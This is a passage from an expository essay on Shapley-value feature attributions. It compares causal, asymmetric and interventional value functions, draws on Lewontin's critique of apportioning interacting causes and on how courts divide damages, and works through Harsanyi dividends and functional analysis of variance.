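The asymmetric method gives the next street 0.2, although wetting that street would do nothing to this one. Heskes and colleagues point out this fault, which disappears if the asymmetric method also uses the causal value function. The disagreement about rain is harder to settle. The causal method averages the natural order with one in which someone wets the road before it is determined whether it rains. The asymmetric method uses only the natural order, so the road gets credit only for what the rain leaves uncertain. Heskes and colleagues think people may prefer the asymmetric method when events follow each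 other in time, because people tend to blame the first cause in a chain.

Frye and colleagues tested their method on a neural network that used US census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. They put age, sex, native country and race before the other eight features and averaged the attributions over many people. Sex had a fairly small attribution when all orders counted, but when these four came first it had the largest of any feature, about 3% of the model's accuracy. That is a substantial part of the network's improvement over always guessing the lower income, since the network was right 85% of the time and guessing would be right 76% of the time.

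The result shows that sex predicts much of the information the model gets from later features, such as occupation and weekly hours. It is weaker evidence about how sex affects people's lives. The feature "relationship" can have the value "husband", which already gives the person's sex, so some of the credit that moves to sex reflects how the census form describes people.

An order can also create differences that aren't in the data. In another experiment, Frye and colleagues explained a network that detected epileptic seizures from one-second recordings of brain activity, each with 178 time steps. The recordings were arbitrary snapshots, so no part was systematically more informative than any other. When earlier steps had to come first, the attributions fell by a factor of about 100 after the first 25 steps. This correctly shows that the later steps add little once the earlier ones are known.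 But reversing the order should give most of the credit to the last steps, so the attributions can't show where in a recording the signs of a seizure lie.

Heskes and colleagues give a simpler example of how dropping symmetry can distort attributions. Suppose a model returns 1 if exactly one of two independent binary features is 1. When the model returns 1, each feature gets 0.25 under all the symmetric methods. If the analyst declares that feature 1 comes before feature 2, the asymmetric attributions become 0 for feature 1 and 0.5 for feature 2, even if feature 1 has no effect on feature 2. The causal attributions stay at 0.25 each, because they depend on the strength of the causal link between the features and not just on their order.

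The right order also depends on the question. To check admissions for discrimination, Frye and colleagues reversed the causal order and put the applicant's choice of department before gender, which influences that choice. They trained networks on two artificial data sets in which women more often applied to the more competitive department. In the first, gender had no other influence on admission, and it received almost no credit once the department was known. In the second, men also got more unrecorded referrals, and gender did receive credit. Measuring gender's whole influence, including its influence through the choice of department, would require putting gender first. The causal graph is the same for both questions, so it doesn't determine which order to use.

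### Crediting arrows instead of features

Attributions to features have to divide credit between rain and the wet road, even though the rain acts only by wetting the road. *Shapley Flow* (Wang, Wiens and Lundberg, 2020) avoids this by crediting the arrows of the causal graph. Each arrow carries a cause's value from a reference case to its effect until the arrow is switched on, when it carries the cause's current value. The method follows one path at a time from a root cause to the model's output, credits every arrow on the path with the resulting change in the output, and averages these credits over the possible orders of the paths.

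Suppose the reference is a dry day without rain, and the road is wet today only because it rained. The warning rises from 0 to 1. The arrows from rain to the road and from the road to the model each get a credit of 1, but this is the same credit at two points on its path, so adding them would count it twice. In general, the credit entering a feature equals the credit leaving it, and the credits on the arrows crossing any cut between the root causes and the output sum to the change in the output.

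Wang and colleagues use these lines to reinterpret the dispute over value functions. If the line runs just before the model, only features the model uses directly get credit, as under the interventional rule. If it runs just after the root causes, everything downstream is treated as part of the model, so the root causes get all the credit, as in the asymmetric method. Assigning credit to every arrow in the graph shows both sets of attributions at once.

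They also found an error in observational attributions. They trained a model on a national nutrition survey of 9,932 people to predict the risk of death, then explained its prediction for a 40-year-old relative to a 35-year-old. Age received 0.1 under the interventional rule and 0.16 under the asymmetric one, which includes age's effect through blood pressure. Its observational attribution was −0.26, as if being five years older were protective. This person's magnesium level was typical of someone older than 40, so when magnesium was revealed before age, learning the person's true age lowered the expected risk.

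A second test is less informative. Wang and colleagues compared several methods with the true direct and indirect effects in linear models, and only Shapley Flow had no error on either. But they calculated the true effects from the same graph that Shapley Flow used. For the nutrition survey, they had drawn that graph themselves, and they call it an oversimplification. Shapley Flow also needs a complete causal graph. Eighteen features can have as many as 153 arrows among them, so its explanation can contain far more numbers than a list of eighteen attributions.

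### Effects on the prediction and effects on the outcome

The effects discussed so far are effects on the model's prediction. Suppose a model predicts an infection from a patient's temperature, and a pill lowers fevers without curing infections. Taking the pill lowers the predicted chance of infection. The causal value function correctly gives the pill a negative attribution, but a patient who saw this as a reason to expect a cure would be wrong.

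To measure effects on the outcome itself, one can replace the prediction f(X) with the actual outcome Y:

v(S) = E[Y | do(X_S = x_S)].

*On Measuring Causal Contributions via do-interventions* (Jung, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues, 2022) calls the resulting attributions do-Shapley values. They are the causal Shapley values of Heskes and colleagues when Y is a model's output, and they give the pill 0 when Y is a patient's infection. Jung and colleagues prove that do-Shapley values are the only attributions that satisfy four axioms. Unlike Shapley's theorem, this result also fixes the value function, because the axioms themselves refer to interventions. One axiom, for example, requires the attributions of any group of features to add up to roughly the average outcome when someone sets those features. A person who wanted to measure something other than the effects of interventions would have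 no reason to accept that axiom.

An analyst can run a model on any input but cannot rerun a patient's illness with different features, so the analyst has to estimate each v(S) from data. Hidden common causes can make that impossible, as severity would in the earlier penicillin example if nobody had recorded it. Jung and colleagues show that observational data are enough if no variable shares a hidden common cause, directly or through a chain of such causes, with something it directly affects.

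Witter, Parafita and colleagues (2026) prove in *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* that an analyst can work out every v(S) from the graph and the data if and only if they can do so for each feature on its own. With ten features, the analyst has to check ten interventions instead of about a thousand.

A causal graph can also eliminate repeated calculations. If rain affects accidents only by wetting the road, setting the rain changes nothing once the road is set to wet. The coalition of road and rain therefore has the same value as the road alone. In a chain of ten causes, a coalition's value depends only on its member nearest the outcome, so 11 calculations, including the baseline, replace 1,024. Some other graphs allow no savings.

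### Partly known and learned graphs

Heskes and colleagues call it "hardly realistic" to require a fully specified causal model in practice. Frye and colleagues make the same point about data sets with hundreds or thousands of features. Both methods therefore accept a partial causal order, such as one that puts season before the weather variables but doesn't order the weather variables themselves. Heskes and colleagues' method also needs the user to say why the features within each group are correlated. If a hidden common cause links them, setting one doesn't change the others, but if they influence each other, setting one changes the others' distribution just as observing it would.

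A user who knows nothing about the causal order can put all the features in one group. Heskes and colleagues show that the attributions are then interventional if she says the features depend on each other because of hidden common causes, and observational if she says they influence each other. So she still has to choose between the two rules, and the choice depends on causal knowledge she has just said she lacks. The 2025 release of *shapr* offers both methods and asks the user for a partial order of the features and a statement of where hidden common causes lie.

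*Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (2025) assumes a complete graph but not the equations that go with it. The graph can include hidden common causes as long as one can still work out every v(S). The paper also assumes that every combination of values has some chance of occurring, which rules out duplicate features and others that can't vary separately.

Witter and colleagues use some graphs that algorithms learned from data. On one learned graph, their estimates of the attributions were much closer to the exact values than those of general-purpose estimators. But the exact values came from the same learned graph, so this shows only that the calculation is accurate if the graph is right. In the road example, a learning algorithm couldn't determine from the data whether the road causes feature 2 or feature 2 causes the road. An analyst could report both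 pairs of attributions. If she lets the algorithm choose a graph, readers will see only one pair and may not realise that it depends on an assumption.

### Matching the value function to the question

Watson (2022), in *Rational Shapley Values*, treats the interventional, observational and causal rules as correct answers to different questions. He recommends the interventional rule to an auditor who wants to know what a model has learned, even if that rule runs the model on impossible inputs. The observational rule suits questions about real cases when causal relationships are unknown or may not apply, as with the pixels of an image. The causal rule suits discovery and planning, because both depend on the effects of changing something in the world.

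Watson trained a random forest to imitate the COMPAS risk scores and assumed that race, age and sex come before the other features in the causal order. Race received more credit under the causal rule than under the interventional one, because the causal rule includes race's assumed effects on features such as prior arrests. Watson still uses the interventional figures for the audit, because the auditor is asking about the algorithm.

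Watson also fits the comparison cases to the person asking, as in the earlier example of Bert and Ernie. Ruth, a simulated user, has a predicted chance of 0.73 of getting a loan, just below the threshold of 0.74. Ordinary attributions would explain why she did slightly better than the average prediction of 0.70, but she wants to know why she was refused. Watson instead compares her with successful applicants who share her demographics. The length of her loan then gets an attribution of −0.115 in log odds and its size gets +0.061, which suggests asking for a shorter loan instead of a smaller one.

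Ruth needs to raise her log odds by only about 0.05, so the suggestion is plausible. But −0.115 is an average over many comparisons, and the model isn't linear. She could check directly whether the bank would accept her by entering a shorter loan into the model.

Watson proves that his method is the only one that satisfies the Shapley axioms and a further axiom, rationality, which requires choosing the comparison cases that give the person asking the best expected result. The user still has to choose the value function, and Watson doesn't always follow his own advice in his examples. For instance, he uses the observational rule for Bert and Ernie, who are planning a change of diet.

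### What a causal graph doesn't fix

The causal value function can still run a model on inputs that never occur. Suppose a hidden common cause makes the two features in the earlier example always equal. Setting feature 1 then does not change feature 2, so the model is run on inputs where the two differ. The causal attributions for the model k are 1.5 and −1, the same extreme values as under the interventional rule.

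The causal rule can give credit to irrelevant facts too. In the example of John Jones, the man who takes birth control pills, sex and pill use are independent and neither causes the other, so the causal rule also gives his pill use −0.0225 of the −0.055 gap.

Restricting the orders helps here. A person's sex comes before any decision about pills, and if sex must also come first in the calculation, it gets the whole −0.055 and the pill gets 0. But this works only because the relevant fact happens to come earlier. If the irrelevant fact had come first, its share would have doubled to −0.045.

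### Effects of causes and causes of effects

A trial that gives a drug to some patients and not to others measures the effect of a cause, meaning what giving the drug does on average. A doctor who asks why one patient recovered wants to know the cause of an effect, meaning what was responsible for something that has already happened.

Every v(S) in a causal attribution is the answer to a question of the first kind: what would the average prediction or outcome be if someone set certain features? The Shapley formula then combines these averages to divide a single prediction or outcome among the features, which looks like an answer to a question of the second kind. Jung and colleagues present do-Shapley values with the example of a video streaming company that expects a customer, Alice, to cancel under a new sales policy. They ask how much each part of the policy contributes to her decision.

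Average effects can't show whether a feature caused a particular person's outcome, even with a perfect graph and unlimited data. Suppose half of customers cancel if the company calls them, and half cancel if it doesn't. The calls might make no difference to anyone, or they might make everyone who would have stayed cancel and everyone who would have cancelled stay. The average effect of a call is zero in both cases, so if calls are the only feature, their do-Shapley value is 0. But if Alice got a call and cancelled, the call caused her to cancel only in the second case. No trial can distinguish the two cases, because nobody can observe the same customer both with and without a call.

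For a model's output, part of the second question has a definite answer, because we can rerun the model on the same input with one value changed. Changing the road from wet to dry changes the warning from 1 to 0, so the warning depended on the wet road. This holds whether the road's attribution is 0.5, 0.3 or 0.1. It is harder to say whether the warning also depended on the rain. The graph and the data show that the road is dry on 90% of days without rain, but not whether it would have been dry today if it hadn't rained.

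## Can credit for one outcome be divided among causes that interact?

Someone can know exactly how an outcome depends on its causes without knowing how much of it to credit to each. The geneticist Richard Lewontin argued that when causes interact, no such amount exists. He was criticising how researchers divide human differences between genes and environment, which closely resembles how SHAP divides a prediction's distance from the average.

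### From a plant's height to its distance from the average

*The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (Lewontin 2006, first published in 1974) compares two pairs of men building a wall. If both men in a pair lay bricks, we can measure their contributions by counting the bricks each laid. If one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, comparing the volume of mortar with the volume of bricks would be absurd. Lewontin thought it even more absurd to ask what proportion of a plant's height comes from fertiliser and what proportion from water, or how many inches of a man's height come from his genes. When causes interact, he wrote, it is "conceptually impossible to assign quantitative values to the causes of that individual event".

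The Shapley formula divides the credit for both pairs of men. If two bricklayers lay 300 and 200 bricks, each gets credit for his own bricks, whichever man is counted first. If a mortar mixer and a bricklayer can build a 500-brick wall together but nothing alone, each gets credit for 250 bricks. The first bricklayer's 300 is a count of bricks he laid, but the mixer's 250 doesn't correspond to any particular bricks in the wall.

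Lewontin's objection applied to causes that act together in every individual, as genes and environment do. He did not object to asking which of two alternative causes was at work. A doctor, for example, can reasonably ask whether a patient's condition comes from one rare gene or from many common genes combined with the environment.

Researchers avoided the problem by changing the question. Instead of dividing a person's height, they divided the difference between that height and the population's average:

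Y − μ = (G − μ) + (E − μ) + GE + e.

Y is the individual's height and μ is the population average. G is the average height of everyone with the same genes, and E is the average height of everyone in the same environment. GE is the interaction, the amount by which the average height of people who share both differs from what the first two terms predict. e covers everything else, such as measurement error.

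Analysis of variance applies this equation to a whole population. The variance is the average squared distance from the mean. If genes and environments vary independently, it splits into one part for each term in the equation. Heritability is the genetic part divided by the total. Lewontin complained that researchers had replaced the thing they wanted to study "almost without noticing it".

### The same causes in different populations

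Lewontin thought that researchers should study the norm of reaction, a table showing the outcome for every combination of genes and environment. Suppose two breeds of plant grow to these heights:

| | Dry soil | Wet soil |
|---|---|---|
| Breed A | 10 cm | 30 cm |
| Breed B | 20 cm | 20 cm |

A plant of breed A in wet soil is 30 cm tall. Its population has two breeds in equal numbers, and half of each breed grows in wet soil. The average height is 20 cm overall and within each breed, while plants in wet soil average 25 cm. The plant is 10 cm taller than the overall average, and the equation divides this difference into 0 cm for breed, 5 cm for water and 5 cm for the interaction.

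If more rain falls and 90% of the soil is wet, the population average rises to 24 cm and breed A's average to 28 cm. The same plant is now 6 cm taller than average, with 4 cm credited to breed, 1 cm to water and 1 cm to the interaction.

The next table covers four populations. The percentages are shares of the variance. The last two columns give the Shapley attributions, in centimetres, for the 30 cm plant, computed for a model that predicts heights perfectly.

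| Population | Breed's share | Water's share | Interaction | Breed's attribution | Water's attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half breed A, half wet | 0% | 50% | 50% | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| Half breed A, 90% wet | 47% | 26% | 26% | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| 90% breed A, half wet | 0% | 90% | 10% | 0.5 | 9.5 |
| 10% breed A, half wet | 0% | 10% | 90% | 4.5 | 5.5 |

Each breed responds to water in the same way in all of these populations. But extra rain raises heritability from 0% to 47%, and a change in the mix of breeds raises water's share from 10% to 90%. Lewontin called the apparent separation of causes "a pure illusion" because the share credited to the environment depends on which genes are common, and vice versa.

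The environment can change a trait even when its heritability is high. If all the soil is wet, the only differences in height are between breeds, so heritability is 100%, yet drying out the soil would reduce breed A's height from 30 cm to 10 cm. Lewontin pointed out that if high heritability ruled out such changes, inherited metabolic disorders could never be treated.

Predicting what would happen if a source of variation disappeared is just as hard. The psychologist Arthur Jensen, who argued that differences in IQ were mostly genetic, described the environmental variance as what would remain without any genetic variation. In the last population in the table, however, the variance that would remain depends on the breed. The total variance is 10, but it would rise to 100 if every plant were breed A, which responds strongly to water, and fall to 0 if every plant were breed B.

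Lewontin made one exception, for causes that are additive, meaning that switching breeds changes the height by the same amount in any soil. In that case, the analysis does measure a causal relationship that holds across populations. He thought that researchers assumed additivity too readily, sometimes because they had found little interaction in their own data. In the plant example, if 99% of the soil is wet, the interaction accounts for only 4% of the variance, but a drought would still make the taller breed the shorter one. Lewontin also plotted older data on the survival of fruit-fly larvae at three temperatures, and many of the genetic types changed rank between temperatures.

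### Do these complaints apply to SHAP?

SHAP changes the question in the same way, so the 7.5 cm it attributes to water isn't the part of the plant's 30 cm that water produced. Lewontin also noted that the environmental term measures height, not rainfall, so a small term could mean either that the environment is close to average or that the plant barely responds to it. Attributions have the same ambiguity. In a linear model, income gets an attribution of zero if the model ignores it or if the applicant's income is average.

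Lewontin called the equation "completely tautological" because GE and e are whatever makes the two sides equal. Efficiency holds by construction too. We learn something about the model from the averages behind an attribution, but not from the fact that the attributions have the right total.

The attributions also depend on the reference population. In the table's first population, water gets three times as much credit as breed for the 30 cm plant, but after the extra rain, water gets a third as much as breed. A SHAP user can at least choose the reference population and report the choice.

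The attributions also don't measure how much the plant's height would change without one of the causes. Moving this plant to dry soil would make it 20 cm shorter, and replacing it with a plant of breed B would make it 10 cm shorter. The attributions can't match these losses, which add up to 30 cm, because the attributions total only 10 cm in three of the populations and 6 cm in the other.

Lewontin's case differs from SHAP's mainly in that a model's norm of reaction is the function f itself. Anyone who can run the plant model can get its whole norm of reaction from four runs. Researchers can't raise the same person in several environments, so they can't measure the norm of reaction for a complex human trait, and analysis of variance may be the best they can do with their data. Even a norm of reaction measured in real plants would hold only for one set of background conditions, such as soil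 acidity, whereas an ordinary model's output depends only on its inputs.

With many features, the table would be too long to read, so people need a summary. But they can still look up any row that matters to them, such as the one for the same applicant with a smaller loan. Lewontin's complaints are therefore a stronger objection to using attributions instead of looking up the relevant row than to using them as a summary.

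### Why forces can be divided and heights can't

Some outcomes with several causes have a separate part for each cause. Sober's *Apportioning causal responsibility* (2010, first published in 1988) considers a particle accelerated by both gravity and electricity. One law gives the gravitational force from the masses, another gives the electrical force from the charges, and the two forces add up. A physicist can work out how much each contributed by studying this one particle.

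We have no similar laws for calculating how many centimetres a plant's genes would produce without an environment, or its environment without genes. The philosopher Elliott Sober therefore distinguishes the question of how much each cause contributed from the question of which cause made the larger difference. Only the second makes sense for a plant's height, and answering it requires a comparison with other plants or other conditions.

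Even with forces, the largest contributor to a total may not explain why the total varies. Suppose gravity pulls a particle with a force of 10 units in every run of an experiment, while an electrical force in the same direction is 2 units in half the runs and 0 in the others. When both forces act, gravity contributes 10 of the 12 units, but only the electrical force accounts for the difference from the runs where gravity acts alone.

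If a model predicts the total force, the baseline is 11, and the Shapley attributions for this run are 0 for gravity and 1 for electricity. They measure differences from the baseline, even though each force's contribution is also well defined here. To get those contributions, 10 and 2, the analyst would have to compare the run with a case in which neither force acts.

### Comparing causes without dividing the outcome

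In *Can ANOVA Measure Causal Strength?*, Northcott (2008) agrees with Lewontin that analysis of variance (ANOVA) measures a cause's strength poorly. In his invented example, a farmer grows equal numbers of three breeds of plant with three fertilisers. The average heights are 80, 50 and 20 for the fertilisers and 55, 50 and 45 for the breeds. ANOVA scores each factor by adding up squared distances from the overall average, which gives 5,400 for fertiliser and 150 for breed.

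This suggests that fertiliser is a much stronger cause than breed, but the farmer can't tell from it what to buy. Suppose she can afford either to use the best fertiliser on 40% of her plants instead of a third, or to switch entirely to the best breed. The extra fertiliser would raise the average height by 3, and the change of breed would raise it by 5. ANOVA also measures variation in height, while a farmer usually cares about the height itself.

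Northcott proposes a simpler measure. The strength of a cause C for an effect E is

E(C₁ & W) − E(C₀ & W),

where C₁ is the cause's actual level, C₀ is some stated alternative, and W is the background, which stays fixed. For a plant of the best breed that gets the best fertiliser and grows to 85, the fertiliser has a strength of 30 relative to the average fertiliser. The breed has a strength of 5 relative to the normal breed.

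Because this measure works for a single plant, Northcott rejects the common view that it makes no sense to apportion responsibility for an individual's traits between genes and environment. He thinks people hold this view because they imagine removing genes or environment completely. If either were missing, there would be no plant, so each would be responsible for the full height of 85. With less extreme alternatives, the two causes can have different strengths.

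This is a good reply to anyone who thinks we can't compare causes in an individual case. But it doesn't divide the outcome, because the strengths needn't add up to any particular total. Genes and environment each have a strength of 85 for a plant that is only 85 tall. For the earlier plant of breed A in wet soil, water has a strength of 20 relative to dry soil and breed a strength of 10 relative to breed B, yet the plant is only 10 cm taller than a plant of breed B in dry soil.

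Northcott also says that breed might reasonably count as more responsible than fertiliser for the height of 85. But in his table, changing the fertiliser alters the height by at least 30, and changing the breed alters it by at most 10. Breed would count as more responsible only if the comparison used an alternative that isn't in the table.

### Can heritability still say something about causes?

Some defenders of heritability accept that it varies between populations. In *Making Sense of Heritability* (2005), the philosopher Neven Sesardić argues that a causal claim can be true of one population even if it doesn't hold in others. He also argues that showing interactions are large requires evidence, not just imaginable norms of reaction. Both points are reasonable, although the example with 99% wet soil shows why little interaction in one population is weak evidence about interaction in another.

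Omri Tal's *From heritability to probability* (2009) uses heritability to estimate how likely it is that genes account for more of an individual's distance from the average than the environment does. If the genetic and environmental parts are additive and independent, both follow bell curves, and heritability is 80%, the genetic part is larger for about 70% of people. This gives heritability a clear meaning for individuals, but only by assuming that the causes don't interact.

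Gao and Zhao (2024), in *Counterfactual Explainability and Analysis of Variance*, keep the interaction and don't divide it. Their measure imagines a twin with the same environment E but new genes G′ drawn at random from the population. The share of the variance that genes explain is

Var(Y(G, E) − Y(G′, E)) / (2 × Var(Y)),

so genes explain a lot if the twins tend to differ a lot. In the plant population with equal numbers of each breed and equal amounts of wet and dry soil, breed explains 50% of the variance and water explains 100%. The total is more than 100% because the interaction counts towards both causes. Gao and Zhao report it as a separate overlap of 50%, which shows that breed matters only through its interaction with water.

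They also give an example in which an outcome is the product of two independent factors, each equally likely to be 1 or −1. Each factor explains 100% of the variance, and so does their interaction. The Shapley formula would give each factor 50% of the variance, and a reader couldn't tell from those figures whether the factors interact.

Gao and Zhao prove that, for independent causes, their measure is the only one, up to scale, that satisfies a set of six axioms. The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies a different set. A uniqueness proof therefore can't show that an interaction has to be divided, because under other reasonable axioms it isn't.

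Lewontin's complaint about populations also applies to their measure. When 90% of the soil is wet, breed explains 74% of the variance and water 53%. The measure also depends on the causal graph. If the first factor in the product example influences the second, the data can look the same even though the first factor explains nothing, because changing it also changes the second so that the product stays the same.

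For real outcomes, the figures can also be impossible to work out, for the same reason that no trial could show whether a call made the streaming customer Alice cancel. Suppose a cause is present half the time, and the outcome is equally likely to be 2 or 0 when it is present and equally likely to be 0 or −2 when it is absent. If removing the cause would have lowered every outcome by 2, it explains 50% of the variance. If removing it would have turned 2 into −2 and left 0 unchanged, it explains 100%. This problem doesn't arise for a model's output.

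Gao and Zhao applied the measure to US income data from 1994 and 2018. To get definite figures, they assumed that people would keep their rank if the causes changed. In most age groups, race, sex and education together explained between 10% and 15% of the variation in the logarithm of income. Between a third and a half of the variation that sex explained came from its interaction with education, which suggests that men and women get different financial returns from education. Their other estimation methods gave considerably different results, so these figures are uncertain. Still, attributions that split credit for this interaction between the two causes would have hidden the possible difference in returns.

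### How courts divide damages

When several people have caused a loss and someone has to pay for it, courts must divide even the part that comes from interaction. Ferey and Dehez (2016), in *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value*, treat the wrongdoers as players in a game where v(S) is the damage that the wrongdoers in S would have caused without the others. Ferey and Dehez call a division unobjectionable if no person or group pays less than the damage they would have caused alone, or more than the damage their involvement added.

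One of their examples is an English case from 2001, *Webb v Barclays Bank*. Mrs Webb, whose leg was weak from childhood polio, fell on her employer's badly maintained forecourt. A hospital then negligently advised her to have the leg amputated. The bank paid her £165,953 and tried to recover part of it from the hospital trust. The court valued the harm from the fall at £53,945 and the further harm from the amputation at £112,008. It held the bank liable for all of the first amount and 25% of the second, and the trust liable for the remaining 75% of the second.

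The bank's negligence alone would have cost £53,945, and the hospital wouldn't have treated Mrs Webb if she hadn't fallen. Any division that charged the hospital trust between nothing and £112,008, the cost of the amputation, would therefore have been unobjectionable. The Shapley value divides that cost equally, so the trust would have paid £56,004. The court charged it £84,006 because it considered the doctors' negligence "much more responsible for the amputation".

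Ferey and Dehez explain the judgment with a weighted Shapley value, which divides the shared part in proportion to weights such as 25 and 75. But they note that when each wrongdoer adds to earlier harm, every unobjectionable division is a weighted Shapley value for some choice of weights. The formula would have fitted any unobjectionable division, so its fit with this one doesn't show that the court measured anything.

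The choice of rule matters too. Suppose one person causes damage of 60, a second adds 30 and a third adds another 30, and none of the later damage would have happened without the earlier acts. These three rules all give unobjectionable divisions:

| Rule | First person | Second person | Third person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 85 | 25 | 10 |
| Nucleolus (makes the strongest complaint as weak as possible) | 82.5 | 22.5 | 15 |
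| Charge each for the damage they added, then reduce every bill equally | 90 | 30 | 0 |

Ferey and Dehez prefer the Shapley value because it is the only rule that charges for the full damage and meets two further conditions. A person's payment must not depend on damage done before they became involved, and someone who adds no immediate damage must pay the same as the next person in the sequence. These principles are sensible for a court, but they concern who should pay, and learning more about how the damage happened wouldn't establish them.

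### Can a division be fair if there are no separate contributions?

Ferey and Dehez find that if two acts were both necessary for a loss, any division of it is unobjectionable, even if one person pays for everything. Likewise, any division of credit between the mixer and the bricklayer is consistent with the facts about who could have built what, and only the symmetry axiom makes their shares equal.

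The Shapley value also gives equal shares when neither act was necessary. *Overdetermined Causation Cases, Contribution and the Shapley Value* (Ferey and Dehez, 2016) describes two people who carelessly start fires that merge and destroy a house, where either fire would have been enough. If people were responsible only when the house would have survived without their fire, both would be cleared. The Shapley value charges each of them half, which seems much fairer. But these halves can't fully describe what each person did, because the split would be the same if neither fire could have destroyed the house alone.

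The paper quotes European legal principles under which, if it is certain that none of several activities caused the whole damage or any determinable part of it, those likely to have contributed are "presumed to have caused equal shares". A court can presume this without finding out how much damage each activity caused. The French jurist Boris Starck went further and denied that any conceivable criterion could measure the causal influence of several factors.

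A division can therefore be fair without matching any separate contributions, but its fairness may depend on facts that v leaves out. Ferey and Dehez quote Peyton Young's warning that symmetry isn't plausible when the parties differ in some other way that matters to the division. If the mixer worked twice as many hours as the bricklayer, paying the mixer two thirds might be fairer than paying him half, even though neither could have built anything alone. In the *Webb* case, the relevant difference was the degree of negligence.

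The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, separates these considerations into two steps. A court first divides the damage into parts according to who caused them, then assigns percentages of responsibility for each part that it can't divide further. This procedure is compatible with Lewontin's argument because it uses causal facts only where they can divide the damage and relies on judgment for the rest.

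People who propose rules for sharing damages also have to say what a good rule should achieve. *Responsibility based allocation of cartel damages* (2023) uses Shapley values to divide damages among firms that fixed prices together. It derives the shares from a set of conditions, such as that the division shouldn't depend on the currency or on whether quantities are in litres or tons. Such conditions can justify a division even if there is no fact about how much of the overcharge each firm caused.

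A model's features have no work or negligence by which to divide credit. For the lender who approves only applicants with both a job and a clean record, giving each feature half the credit for their interaction treats the two alike, which may be the most natural convention. But a 70–30 split would be compatible with the same model, and no further run of the model could show that it was wrong.

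## What does the Shapley formula do with an interaction?

The Shapley formula divides every interaction equally among the features that take part in it. Even if this division makes sense, it hides the interaction, because each feature's share is added to its individual effect and only the total is shown. Several newer methods report interactions separately, which makes their output longer.

### Harsanyi dividends

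The proof that only one rule satisfies the Shapley axioms writes any game as a sum of all-or-nothing games, each with a prize for one group of players. Game theorists call these prizes Harsanyi dividends, after the economist John Harsanyi. In terms of v, the dividend of a coalition S is

a(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) × v(T),

where T runs over every coalition within S, including S itself and the empty one. Adding up the dividends of all the coalitions within S gives v(S) again, so the dividends contain the same information as the value function.

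In x₁ × x₂ at (1, 1), the pair has a dividend of 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.25. The empty coalition and each single feature also have dividends of 0.25.

When features become known one at a time, v gains a coalition's dividend at the moment the last member of that coalition is revealed. Over all the orders, each member comes last equally often, so each gets an equal part of the dividend:

φᵢ = Σ a(S) / |S|,

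where S runs over the coalitions that contain i. In the example, this gives each feature 0.25 + 0.25/2 = 0.375, as before.

A feature's share of an interaction can also cancel its separate effect. In the earlier example of a relevant feature with an attribution of 0, the dividends are 0.25 for feature 1, 0.5 for feature 2 and −0.5 for the pair. Feature 1 gets half of the pair's −0.5, which cancels its own 0.25 and leaves an attribution of 0 that doesn't show either number.

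### An additive model with the same attributions

Consider the model g = −0.5 + 0.75(x₁ + x₂), again with two independent features that are each 1 half the time.

| Input | x₁ × x₂ | g |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 0.25 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 0.25 |
| (0, 0) | 0 | −0.5 |
| Average | 0.25 | 0.25 |

At (1, 1), each feature of g is 0.5 above its average and has a coefficient of 0.75, so its attribution is 0.375. The two models therefore have the same prediction, baseline and attributions. But g has no interaction, and changing x₂ to 0 lowers its output by 0.75, compared with 1 for x₁ × x₂. Someone who has only the attributions at (1, 1) can't tell which model produced them.

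Under the interventional rule, an additive model can be built that gives the same attributions for almost any prediction. Each feature's coefficient is its attribution divided by its value minus its average, which works as long as no feature is exactly average.

The range of possible outputs sometimes rules out the twin. A model that predicts probabilities can't return −0.5, and x₁ × x₂ is the only model with outputs between 0 and 1 that has this baseline and this prediction. But the two hospitals in the strep example are also twins, one with an interaction and one without, and all their recovery rates are possible, so the range doesn't rule out either one.

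Comparing several cases can reveal the difference. At (1, 0), feature 1 gets 0.125 from x₁ × x₂ and 0.375 from g. *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* (Bordt and von Luxburg, 2022) explains why the points often scatter around a curve when a feature's attributions are plotted against its values. Cases with the same value of the feature get different shares of its interactions. An additive model has no interactions to share, so a feature's interventional attributions all lie on one curve.

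They checked this on a generalized additive model, which adds up one curve per feature, so it can be nonlinear without having interactions. They trained the model on survey data about commuting and ran Kernel SHAP with its default settings. For the feature they plotted, the attributions lay almost exactly on the model's curve, even where the curve jumped.

### Functional analysis of variance

Lewontin's equation divides a plant's deviation from the average height into parts for breed, water and their interaction. Functional analysis of variance does the same for a whole function. It expresses f as the sum of a constant, a term for each feature, a term for each pair of features, and so on up to a term that depends on all the features.

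There are many ways to do this, because one can move part of an interaction into the terms for single features and back. If the features are independent, requiring every term to average zero over each of its features leaves only one way. For the running example, it is

x₁ × x₂ = 0.25 + 0.5(x₁ − 0.5) + 0.5(x₂ − 0.5) + (x₁ − 0.5)(x₂ − 0.5).

At (1, 1), the four terms are the dividends, and each equals 0.25. With independent features, the dividends always match the terms of functional analysis of variance. In Lewontin's equation for the 30 cm plant, the breed term was 0 cm, the water term 5 cm and the interaction 5 cm. Splitting the interaction equally between breed and water gives their Shapley attributions, 2.5 cm and 7.5 cm.

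Bordt and von Luxburg prove a more general one-to-one correspondence between value functions and ways of writing f as a sum with one term for each set of features. It holds for every value function for which v(S) depends only on the values of the features in S and v(all features) is the prediction. An analyst who chooses a value function therefore also chooses how much of a prediction counts as interaction. For x₁ × x₂, filling in unknown features from the reference case (0, 0) makes v zero until both features are known, so neither feature has a separate effect and the pair's dividend is the whole prediction of 1.

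The observational rule can produce an interaction term for a model that has no interactions. In the example of the unreliable copy, the model returns x₁ and ignores x₂. At (1, 1), its observational dividends are 0.5 for the original, 0.4 for the copy and −0.4 for the pair. The pair's dividend is negative because the two features carry much of the same information, which their separate dividends count twice. The interventional dividends are 0.5, 0 and 0. Bordt and von Luxburg prove that the interventional rule recovers additive models however the features depend on each other, while the observational rule requires the features to be independent. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) gives a related warning about the Shapley–Taylor index, which can give credit to features the function ignores when it is computed with the observational rule.

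### Three ways to report interactions

An interaction index assigns numbers to groups of features as well as to single features. The user chooses an order, the size of the largest group that gets a number. At order 2, single features and pairs get numbers, and the index needs a rule for any larger interactions.

All the indices below satisfy versions of additivity, symmetry and the null player axiom. When only single features get scores, adding efficiency leaves the Shapley value as the only possible rule. It no longer determines a single rule when groups of features get scores too, and the indices differ in which axioms they add or drop.

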